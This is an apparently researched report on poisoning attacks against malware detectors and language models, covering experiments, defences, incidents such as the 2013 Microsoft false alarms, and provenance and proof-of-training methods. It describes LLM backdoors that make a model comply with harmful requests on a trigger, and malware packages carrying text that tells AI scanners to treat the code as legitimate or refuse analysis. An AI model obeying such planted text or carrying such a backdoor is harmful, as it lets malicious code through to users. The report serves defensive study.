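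Yang and colleagues' attack changes a few chosen verdicts. Dolejš and colleagues measured broader damage, to recall, the share of all malware that a detector catches. They took working malware and added imports (references to functions in outside libraries) or sections (blocks of a program file) copied from harmless programs. They then labeled the altered malware harmless themselves and added it to a detector's training data, whereas Yang and colleagues got their false labels from real engines.

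| Added to each planted file | Poisoned share | Recall | False alarm rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | none | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

This detector gives each file a score between 0 and 1 and flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. In the most damaging case, ROC AUC fell by only 0.0004, which means the poisoned detector still ranked files almost as well as the clean one.

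The threshold, however, had risen by about a third, and a higher threshold flags fewer files, both malicious and harmless. The detector missed 1,397 of 10,000 malicious files, up from 528, while false alarms on 10,000 harmless files fell from 320 to 92. False alarms would probably not have fallen so sharply if the detector had only become worse at telling malware from harmless programs.

The loss probably comes from how the threshold is set. Dolejš and colleagues tuned their detector for a low false alarm rate. Malware planted with a harmless label still tends to get a high malware score, so it counts as a false alarm during tuning. Tuning then raises the threshold to reduce the apparent false alarm rate, and real malware that scores below the new threshold goes undetected. This is an inference from the published figures. Dolejš and colleagues attribute the loss to label noise, which fits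 this explanation because the wrong labels would mislead the tuning.

If the explanation is right, a vendor could recover much of the lost recall by resetting the threshold on a small set of files with trusted labels. The figures do not prove it, because ROC AUC averages over every possible threshold and can hide a loss of recall at the very low false alarm rates at which malware scanners operate. The study does not compare the recall of the clean and poisoned detectors at the same false alarm rate, which would settle the question. Either way, a vendor that monitored only ROC AUC between updates would have missed an 8.7-point fall in recall.

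The lightest alteration, adding two imports, did the most harm with the fewest files. The reported rates imply that the stand-in model the attacker practised on missed about 31% of the malware before any alteration. Adding two imports raised that figure only to 32.6%. Adding eight imports and eight sections raised it to 65.4%, yet those files did much less damage in training. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the detector's boundary between malicious and benign.

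Dolejš and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when the same kind of planted malware was correctly labelled, but they do not give the numbers. This is consistent with the findings of Severi and colleagues, whose correctly labelled files were harmless programs containing a trigger. Malware labelled as malware gives the detector accurate training data. Accurate labelling would therefore have prevented the loss of recall, but not the backdoor.

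The experiment was small. It used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, and Dolejš and colleagues call it preliminary.

### How the tested defences performed

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of finding planted files before training. The best was an isolation forest, which singles out items unlike the rest of a collection. Against two of their three ways of building a trigger, it removed all 6,000 planted files and restored detection of triggered malware to 99%. It also removed about 11,000 genuine harmless files out of 300,000. It succeeded only when restricted to the 32 most important features, and on the full feature set it found about 1% of the planted files.

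The third kind of trigger imitated combinations of properties common in real harmless programs, and the isolation forest found only 204 of the 6,000. But this trigger was also the weakest. With no defence, the decision-tree detector still caught 83% of the malware that carried it, compared with 56% and 59% for the two conspicuous kinds. The filter therefore helped somewhat even against an attacker who could get past it, because it ruled out the more effective triggers.

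Other defences inspect the finished model. MNTD, the strongest of those tested in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, trains thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor that protected any malware, but between 0.518 and 0.545 against backdoors that protected a single malware family. A clean result from such a scanner is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor protecting only one attacker's malware.

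Yang and colleagues tested six published defences against their attack at its highest budget. The defences reduced average attack success from 92% to between 82% and 87% with 13-engine labels, and from 98% to between 89% and 93% with Defender labels. Five of the defences removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The planted files made up less than 5% of each class, so a filter that ranked them correctly would have removed them all. Yang and colleagues say these filters look for outliers, unusual training behaviour or a shared trigger, but the planted files are valid programs that closely resemble normal ones. The sixth defence was the five-part vote, whose certificate covers far fewer than 100 planted files.

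Some results for individual detectors differ greatly from the averages. Removing files according to their training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each one, cut attack success on one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. On one of the raw-byte detectors, three of the six defences made the attack more successful, and the five-part vote raised its success rate from 87% to 95%. Small differences between the defences probably mean little, since the study's printed averages differ by up to about 1.9 percentage points from the means of its own figures for each detector.

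Dolejš and colleagues report a much better result for a filter that checks files before ingestion. It uses three models: one examines a file's byte distribution, another its text strings and libraries, and the third its structure. The file enters the training data only if all three agree on a label. The filter stopped 95.6% of the planted files that had eight added imports and eight added sections, compared with 94.2% for the structural model alone.

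That figure applies to the most heavily altered files, but the files with two added imports did the most damage, so it is not a measure of protection. Dolejš and colleagues describe import changes as highly detectable, but they give no filtering rate for the lightly altered files and do not report the detector's recall after filtering. The filter also kept only 84.5% of clean data. In a feed of 560,000 files a day, the vendor would have to discard about 87,000 clean files or examine them by other means. Lan and colleagues found a similar problem on Android, where defences designed for correctly labelled poison could reduce performance by more than would be acceptable in production.

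None of these defences faced a fully adaptive test. Yang and colleagues did not tailor their planted files to the six defences, and most of the attacks succeeded anyway. In Dolejš and colleagues' experiment, the attacker worked against a stand-in model and did not adjust to the filter, so the 95.6% figure may overstate how well the filter would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

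### A fixed number of documents in language models

An assistant built on a purchased language model depends on training data that the security vendor never saw. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of that data an attacker needs to control. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

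Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (short pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

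The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The experiment covered 72 models, with three training runs for each configuration.

The gibberish backdoor is a convenient test because it is harmless and researchers can measure it without further training. But it is very different from what an attacker wants from a poisoned detector, which is a plausible "harmless" verdict on the attacker's files. A model that responds to a trigger with nonsense would attract attention. The number 250 therefore should not be applied to security products.

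In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger was present. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Deciding whether to refuse a request resembles deciding whether an email is malicious, so the result should concern a vendor that fine-tunes a model on customers' mail. However, the study did not test any model on classifying emails or files.

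It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted in a base model would survive into a finished product. In a separate test, the researchers planted a backdoor with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through the fine-tuning and safety training that commercial models undergo, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A security vendor's own fine-tuning would add another round of training after those.

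The study undermines the common reassurance that outsiders supply only a tiny percentage of a vendor's training data. If an attack needs a fixed number of examples, those examples become a smaller percentage as the training data grow, but the attacker doesn't have to plant any more of them. Whether this holds for malware detectors is unknown. Yang and colleagues varied the number of planted files but kept the clean training set the same size, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of planted files from the effect of their share of the data.

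### From the laboratory to a vendor's pipeline

None of these experiments ran inside a vendor's pipeline. The researchers put the planted files directly into the training data, and Yang and colleagues say that their results depend on the files being collected. They did not test checks on where files came from, filters for duplicates, later rescanning or manual review.

Duplicate filtering could matter a great deal. Each target in their experiment had up to 100 planted files, nearly all slight variants of one another. Dolejš and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their own collection before they began, using a hash that gives similar files similar values. If a vendor's filter reduced each group of variants to one file, the attacker would have fewer files than the smallest budget Yang and colleagues tried, which was five. An attacker who expected such a filter could make the variants less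 alike, but the files might then not resemble the target closely enough for the attack to work. Only an experiment with the filter in place would show whether such an attacker could still succeed.

Rescanning might help for a different reason. Engines revise their verdicts, so a label that was wrong on the day of upload may be correct a month later. The protection depends on whether the vendor retrains before or after the correction.

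It is also unknown how many planted files an attack would need in a commercial training set. Yang and colleagues trained on about 168,700 files, while Severi and colleagues say commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions. In a training set of 100 million files, 0.06% would be 60,000 planted files for one target, which a vendor might well notice. If 100 files were still enough, the vendor probably wouldn't notice them.

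The experiments also tested learned detectors on their own. Products often run such a detector first, followed by signatures and slower analysis, which may still catch malware that the poisoned detector misses. These later checks help less against a targeted false alarm if the product blocks a file as soon as one component flags it.

A vendor may therefore be right that a published attack would fail against its product. To show this, the vendor would have to repeat the experiment on a copy of its own pipeline and submit the crafted files through the public upload route. It would then have to record how many of the files reach the training data, what labels they have, and how many targets the retrained detector classifies differently.

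## Incidents in deployed products

Attackers have tried to poison security products in everyday use, and in at least two cases the products then blocked harmless software. Most other public cases document an attempt but not its effect. The best-documented evasion failures come from researchers who tested commercial products.

### Harmless programs blocked as malware

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), Microsoft's own account, puts the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, then found that its automated systems had taken in hundreds of doctored copies of clean files on 6 March. The copies contained fragments of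 the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that the doctored files came through VirusTotal, where someone had anonymously submitted about 300 of them. Many vendors passed the files to each other and wrote detections for them. Microsoft's system mistook them for disguised malware and generated a signature that also matched the clean code they shared with the genuine programs. A partner company copied a signature and blocked harmless software too.

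This was poisoning in the sense that crafted inputs changed later verdicts. Batchelder and Jia describe a system that classified files and wrote signatures automatically, but they do not say it trained a model on the files. The case is therefore direct evidence about automated ingestion and only indirect evidence about learned detectors.

A second wave began in late April, with about 2,000 junk files that seemed designed to find weak types of signature. It nearly caused another false alarm. Two crafted files also appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing laboratory. Testers check their samples, but Batchelder and Jia found that they ultimately trust the vendors who supply them. If a test set is contaminated, a product can score higher by flagging harmless files.

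Microsoft responded by detecting doctored clean files automatically, requiring a stricter match for one type of signature, and watching for unusual telemetry. It also wanted companies that share samples to state where they got them. When it searched three months of records for signs that attackers had already used its products against someone's software, it found six suspicious events but could not reach a conclusion about them.

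Kaspersky Lab had a similar problem in November 2012, when its products flagged the Steam games client, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ messaging program. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, the firm's co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that for several months its researchers had been receiving slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other exchanges. The firm's systems stored these copies, several dozen in total, as malicious. The false alarms started only when the real developers released new versions, which closely resembled the stored copies. Testing the detector on existing software could have missed the problem, because the new versions did not exist yet. Kaspersky Lab then changed its detection algorithms, but altered files kept arriving through 2013.

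### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of running such attacks itself (reprinted by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They said the company had sent doctored files to VirusTotal, on and off for more than ten years, so that rivals including Microsoft, AVG and Avast would flag harmless software. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller firms he thought were copying his product. They would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case.

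Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". When Reuters followed up two weeks later with leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine and that the anonymous sources who supplied them had a hidden agenda.

The accusation remains unproven. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast declined to comment on it, though they had already said that unknown parties had tried to cause false alarms in their products. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier said he suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Batchelder had told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because he cared more about fixing a system built on trust.

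There is better evidence that antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which VirusTotal received ten harmless files and was falsely told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus firm Dr.Web, described a similar experiment to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web gave a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them, and a week later about half of all products did, although Dr.Web never flagged them itself.

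Requiring several engines to agree on a label is a weaker safeguard when engines copy each other's verdicts. If four of five engines copy the fifth, the attacker has to fool only one. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

### False reports to Gmail and a flood of ransomware variants

Spammers have attacked Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google researcher Elie Bursztein counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He wrote that the most advanced spam groups did this regularly.

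Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's verdicts. He recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new model with the previous one, and requiring it to pass a fixed test set before launch. He does not say which of these measures Gmail had in place at the time. The post is therefore good evidence that attackers try to poison learned detectors, but it does not show how well the filter resisted.

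MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case of suspicious submissions to a virus-sharing platform. *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a copy of the entry in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, says researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had submitted many samples to the platform in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one original file into many variants. Some variants would not run, yet vendors still classified them as the ransomware. PromptRiskDB, another copy of the catalogue, dates the case to 2020.

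The evidence for this case is weaker than its name suggests. One edit to the catalogue's files, MITRE's *updated case study mapping and source*, changed a statement that the samples were poisoning the models to say that they "could" do so. Another version, MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that the samples poisoned the dataset the models use. AVID lists only VirusTotal as an affected system. The case shows that someone could put many crafted files into a source of training data and have them labelled, but not that any detector became worse.

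### Evasion of Cylance and the copying of Proofpoint's scores

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that appending pieces of text from a video game to otherwise unchanged malware often got it past the product. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered files, including the top ten malware programs of May 2019.

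The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a body that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gave a lower reported success rate of about 85%, and Cylance's own tests found 50%. The notice adds that the attack would take little effort at either rate; an attacker whose first file fails can alter another.

Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed that attackers could bypass the product's anti-malware component and promised a fix within days. On 21 July it disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal, saying that the technique worked against one component in certain circumstances. BlackBerry announced that it had added checks for tampering when the software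 extracts features from a file, trained the model to notice when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. The center expected the patch to block the published text strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but it thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. If so, Cylance had fixed the flaw in its business product but left home users exposed.

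Adding the text from the game to almost any malware could make Cylance's product classify it as harmless, much as a backdoor trigger would. There is no public evidence that anyone had poisoned Cylance's training data. A detector can pick up such a shortcut from ordinary training or from its designers' choices, and a buyer who finds one cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether an attacker planted it.

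NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the public list of known software flaws, says that Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter, put its scores in the headers of emails. Anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the scoring model and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that scored well. An outsider could get the headers from bounce messages, which some customers' mail servers sent back when the recipient did not exist.

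Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the exposed number was an interim spam score that the product did not use directly to block mail, and that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint recommended that customers use a setting that rejects mail to nonexistent recipients, and said they could also remove the scores from their headers.

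Proofpoint's defence is reasonable, because copying one component's scores does not defeat a whole product. But the company offered no test results showing how often emails written with the help of a copied model got through. The CVE entry shows that outsiders could learn about the filter, but not how much this would help a spammer.

### Text addressed to AI scanners

Some malware now contains text meant for language models that inspect code. One package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, imitated a popular programming tool. It contained a line telling the reader to forget everything it knew and treat the code as legitimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports that the line had no function in the program and that a scanner from the firm Koi Security flagged it. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user uploaded the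 package in February 2024, and it was still available in December 2025, with 18,988 downloads.

The downloads and the length of time the package stayed available do not show that the text fooled anyone. Developers may have installed the package without scanning it, or used scanners that don't involve a language model. Koi Security also has a commercial interest in the story, since its *Two Years, 17K Downloads* ends by inviting readers to see the scanner that caught the package.

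The technique had become part of larger campaigns by June 2026. Researchers found 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the main registry of Python software, on top of 37 they had found earlier. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reports that the latest samples combined ordinary malware with text that Python ignores but a language model might read as an instruction. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malicious file that opened with a long message to the model, which is indirect prompt injection through a code file instead of an email.

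Some of the text is meant to stop the analysis altogether. According to an assessment posted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, such text can make a poorly built scanner refuse the task, become confused, or reach a verdict before it gets to the malware. The assessment also describes the technique as "not a magical bypass against static detection", because conventional rules and code analysis still work.

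These cases show that attackers are targeting language-model scanners, but not how often the text works. A buyer could ask what a product does when its model refuses to analyse a file. If the product treats a refusal as a clean result, an attacker can get a malicious file through just by triggering a refusal.

### Why there are so few public cases

None of the four poisoning cases is documented at every step from a crafted input to a changed model to a wrong verdict on a customer's machine.

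| Case | Wrong verdicts | Change to a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, 2012 | Customers' products blocked harmless programs | Not stated; the system compared files with a malware database |
| Microsoft, 2013 | Customers' products blocked harmless programs | Not stated; the system generated signatures |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Not stated | Not stated |
| VirusTotal variants, 2020 | Several vendors labelled broken files as ransomware | Not shown |

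Both cases with a confirmed effect on customers involved false alarms. This may be because false alarms are easier to cause, as Yang and colleagues found when they submitted altered files to VirusTotal. They are also much easier to notice. When Microsoft's product blocked printer software, many customers called, and Batchelder worked out the cause in about six hours. If poisoning had instead made the product ignore one criminal's ransomware, nobody would have called until the ransomware struck, and even then the failure would have looked like an ordinary missed detection.

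Security products also make harmful errors by accident, which makes attacks harder to recognise. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, for instance, came from the vendor's own faulty update. Reuters reported in 2015 that the damage from deliberate false alarms was hard to assess because similar errors happened by accident, and because vendors often caught the errors after only a few customers were affected.

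Vendors have also been slow to talk publicly about attacks. Microsoft described the March 2013 attack at an industry conference that October. The companies affected by the 2012–13 attacks met privately, and AVG's former technology chief spoke to Reuters about his company's experience two years after it ended. Other vendors may have had similar cases and never disclosed them. The public record therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate of successful attacks, and having fewer known incidents does not show that a product is safer.

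A more reassuring explanation is that successful poisoning really is rare, because attackers may not need it. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all antivirus products, and others that disguise files and guarantee the result. A criminal who can get past today's detector this way has little reason to plant files and wait for the vendor to retrain. The Cylance bypass required even less effort. This explanation is plausible, but the rarity of successful poisoning would not show whether a product could withstand it. The explanation also suggests that poisoning would become more attractive if vendors made evasion harder.

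Existing filters may also work. AVG received waves of doctored files about four times a year for roughly four years. Its former technology chief said the waves stopped after the company added special filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came in early 2013, but Microsoft was still receiving crafted files that October, so the attackers had evidently not all given up. AVG's filters may therefore be why the waves stopped there, though the attackers could also have moved on to other targets. A vendor that makes the same argument today should be able to show how many crafted files its filters have caught and how it knows that others did not get through.

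## Records of where training data and labels came from

AVG's former technology chief credited the company's filters with ending the waves of doctored files. A vendor can support such a claim only if it recorded which files arrived, where they came from and what it did with them. A provenance record holds this history for training data, labels and models. Good records make poisoning easier to investigate and undo, but they cannot show that a file is harmless. The more elaborate methods of securing records protect mainly against a dishonest vendor or a break-in, and do little against an outsider who uploads a crafted file through the normal channel.

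### What a useful record holds

A vendor needs one record for each training sample and another for each model. In the invented example below, a competitor of the firm that makes ledger.exe has uploaded a doctored copy of the program to a public scanning service. The vendor requires five engines to agree before it labels a file malicious.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| **Sample** | |
| File hash | 9c41…e07b |
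| Received | 6 March 2026, 14:02 |
| Source | Public scanning service, through a partner's feed |
| Submitter class | Anonymous upload |
| Label when accepted | Malicious |
| Label source | 7 of 60 antivirus engines (names and versions stored) |
| Later label changes | 20 March: 2 of 60 engines; label now harmless |
| **Model** | |
| Version | 8.14, trained from scratch |
| Training data | Version of 10 March, with the hash of the complete file list |
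| Code | Versions of the training program and feature extractor |
| Base model | None |
| Training run | Date, settings, random seed and build server |

Any change to the file changes its hash, so the hash identifies one version. The source field has to list every firm that passed the file on. Otherwise an anonymous upload that arrives in a partner's feed looks like the partner's own sample. After the 2013 attack, Microsoft wanted companies to share this information.

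Other products need different entries. For a detector that learns on the customer's network, the record should give the dates of the learning period and the machines it covered. For an assistant built on a language model, it should list the base model, the fine-tuning examples and the reference documents the assistant can consult.

### Accurate records of crafted files

Provenance shows who supplied a file, who has held it, and whether anyone has altered it since, but not how training on the file will affect a detector. Every entry in the invented record could therefore be true, and the file could still be an attack.

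The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends attaching cryptographically protected information about origin to media files, but notes that this information alone cannot show whether the content is true. It also advises buyers of data and models to require a formal certificate from their suppliers. The certificate covers only data already known to be compromised, so a supplier could sign it honestly and still pass on a newly crafted file.

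Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the files stay on other people's sites. If a site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the files, a technique called split-view poisoning. The guidance says that gaining control of enough data for this attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost $60. Storing a hash of each file with its address defeats the attack, because a replaced file no longer matches its hash.

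The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before a copy is made, so that editors have no time to correct them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashing the published copy would not reveal the bad edits, because a hash detects only changes made after it was recorded. It would also miss the tampering in ledger.exe, which was doctored before it arrived.

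### Labels that change

A file's label can be wrong even when the record of its origin is accurate, because antivirus engines revise their verdicts. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu et al., 2020) measures these changes using a year of daily verdicts from 65 engines on more than 14,000 files. Requiring a minimum number of engines to agree helped, but a badly chosen minimum caused other problems. Some groups of engines also gave strongly correlated verdicts, so agreement within those groups is weaker evidence that a label is correct.

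A vendor should therefore store which engines flagged a file and when, not just the final label. It should also keep the old label when a new one arrives. In the invented record, the label changed on 20 March, after the vendor had trained model 8.14 on the old one. If the vendor had overwritten the old label, nobody could later explain why the model flagged ledger.exe.

A vendor with a full label history can count how many of the labels used to train a released model have since changed, and how many of those changed labels belonged to files from anonymous submitters. It could give a buyer both counts without revealing any files. A low count would be only mildly reassuring, because a false label like those Yang and colleagues obtained from engines can stay wrong until somebody notices.

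### Hashing and signing the data

If a vendor digitally signs a record, nobody without the secret key can alter it undetected. The NSA guidance recommends a signed database where staff can add entries but cannot change existing ones undetected. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, the vendor checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the vendor stops the run and audits the whole database.

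These measures protect the data after the vendor has accepted it. An intruder who relabels files in the database will either leave invalid signatures or have to sign with a stolen key, which the record will identify. An employee with permission to change labels can still sign a false one, but the record will show who did it.

Hashes for a collection of files take little storage. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for the estimated 560,000 new malware samples a day would fill about 18 megabytes. Collecting reliable information about sources and keeping it attached to each file is harder. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, warn that hashing is difficult for very large datasets and for collections such as shared document stores. This affects a language-model assistant more than a malware scanner, because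 the documents the assistant consults may change at any time.

The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, but extra clean data did little to stop the attacks in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A vendor should test whether a larger training set protects against poisoning before treating it as a defence.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use it to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. A version for AI adds models and datasets. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation, can both record where a dataset came from and which earlier models a model was derived from.

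Governments have since begun to set out what such a list should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published about 50 elements, several of which are directly relevant to poisoning. The entry for each dataset includes its hash, its sources, and how the supplier collected and labelled it. The entry for each model includes the model it was adapted from. Another element describes how the system uses data and can include whether it uses that data to improve the model, from which a buyer could learn whether customer feedback enters training. None of this is mandatory, and the French cybersecurity agency expects the G7 document to change as the technology develops (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

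These entries describe a dataset as a whole. A buyer might learn that a scanner's training data includes public uploads with labels from antivirus engines, but not which uploads or which labels. The vendor still needs its own sample-by-sample records to trace an attack.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with agencies from many other countries, covers software in general. It adds no elements specific to AI and allows an SBOM to omit files that are not code. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum with an SBOM that names every software library in a detector but leaves out the training data. A buyer who wants to know about training data should ask for the G7 elements by name.

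CISA's document says that whoever writes the list should state whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld. This matters for a base model because a vendor that withholds the origin of its training data may still have good records, while one that doesn't know the origin can't trace the data. CISA also says that customers should have a way to ask about withheld security information, and may treat a list as incomplete if it leaves out essential details.

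A bill of materials is its author's declaration. A signature shows that the list has not changed since its author signed it, but CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems. The main effort is in gathering the information, which Friedman and Leiserson expect shared tools and definitions to make easier. They report that a growing number of security companies offer some form of AI bill of materials to customers, and that more than one major contractor claims to keep them internally, but they do not name the contractors. Selling a tool for making these lists does not show that a company has documented its own detector.

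### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a particular program ran on a genuine chip.

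For a detector, the program in the enclave would read the training data, record its hash, train the model and include the model's hash in the signed statement. The statement would show that this code turned this data into this model. It would rule out the possibility that a contractor secretly trained on different data or replaced the model afterwards. A buyer would still have to trust the chip's design and the code inside the enclave, and an independent reviewer would need to read that code.

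The NSA guidance recommends secure enclaves for processing training data. Training in an enclave should take much less computation than producing a cryptographic proof, because the chip trains the model in the ordinary way. The vendor does need suitable hardware and may have to adapt its training software. A vendor that advertises "confidential computing" may be using enclaves only to keep customers' data private, so a buyer who wants evidence about training should ask for a signed statement that covers the training data and the released model.

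### Proof that a model came from declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to verify a model's training data without relying on special hardware. The trainer gives a checker the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the checker repeats a few segments and applies a test that needs less to the rest.

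The cheaper test uses the fact that a model performs unusually well on examples it has just seen. If loss measures how badly a model W predicts an example d, the model's memorisation of d is:

M(d, W) = (average loss on data kept out of training) − (loss on d)

In experiments with GPT-2 and other language models, memorisation of training examples was highest, on average, in the first copy of the model saved after it had trained on them. If memorisation of the declared data doesn't rise in this way, the trainer probably didn't use that data.

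The test also gives an approximate upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. Suppose the checker measures memorisation increases for examples kept out of training and notes the range that contains the lowest 10%. If the trainer skipped an entire segment, about 10% of that segment's examples should fall in the same range. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment (2% divided by 10%).

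The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the cost of training. They also make the trainer commit to its random seed in advance, which limits a dishonest trainer's ability to plant a backdoor through the choice of seed. But Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust. The checker needs access to the data and the model, and is almost certain to miss a false declaration that differs from the real data in only a few examples. Five planted files were enough for some of Yang and colleagues' attacks, and a vendor's employee could probably leave that many off the declaration unnoticed.

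Zero-knowledge proofs can close this gap while keeping the data secret. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The trainer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the training data without disclosing it. The proof then shows that running a stated training procedure on that data produces the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Of these systems, ZKBoost is probably the closest to a malware scanner, since decision trees are common in malware detection.

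Proving how a large neural network was trained is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, one graphics processor would need 14 to 29 days to prove 10,000 steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds a step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps. Checking the finished proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop. A vendor might accept such a delay in producing the proof for a model it updates twice a year, but not for one it retrains every day.

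Some systems need much less computation because they prove something narrower. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training with a single evaluation of the model, so the computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps. In a test with 800 training examples, *ZKPROV* (2025) linked a fine-tuned language model to its dataset in less than a second. A vendor that cites one of these systems should say which statement it proves. All of them are research systems, so a buyer should not assume that any security vendor uses them in a product.

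Even a perfect proof shows only that the model was trained on the data the vendor declared. If that data includes the competitor's doctored ledger.exe, the proof will correctly show that the model learned from it. These methods are valuable against a dishonest supplier or employee, but they should not reassure a buyer who is mainly worried about public uploads.

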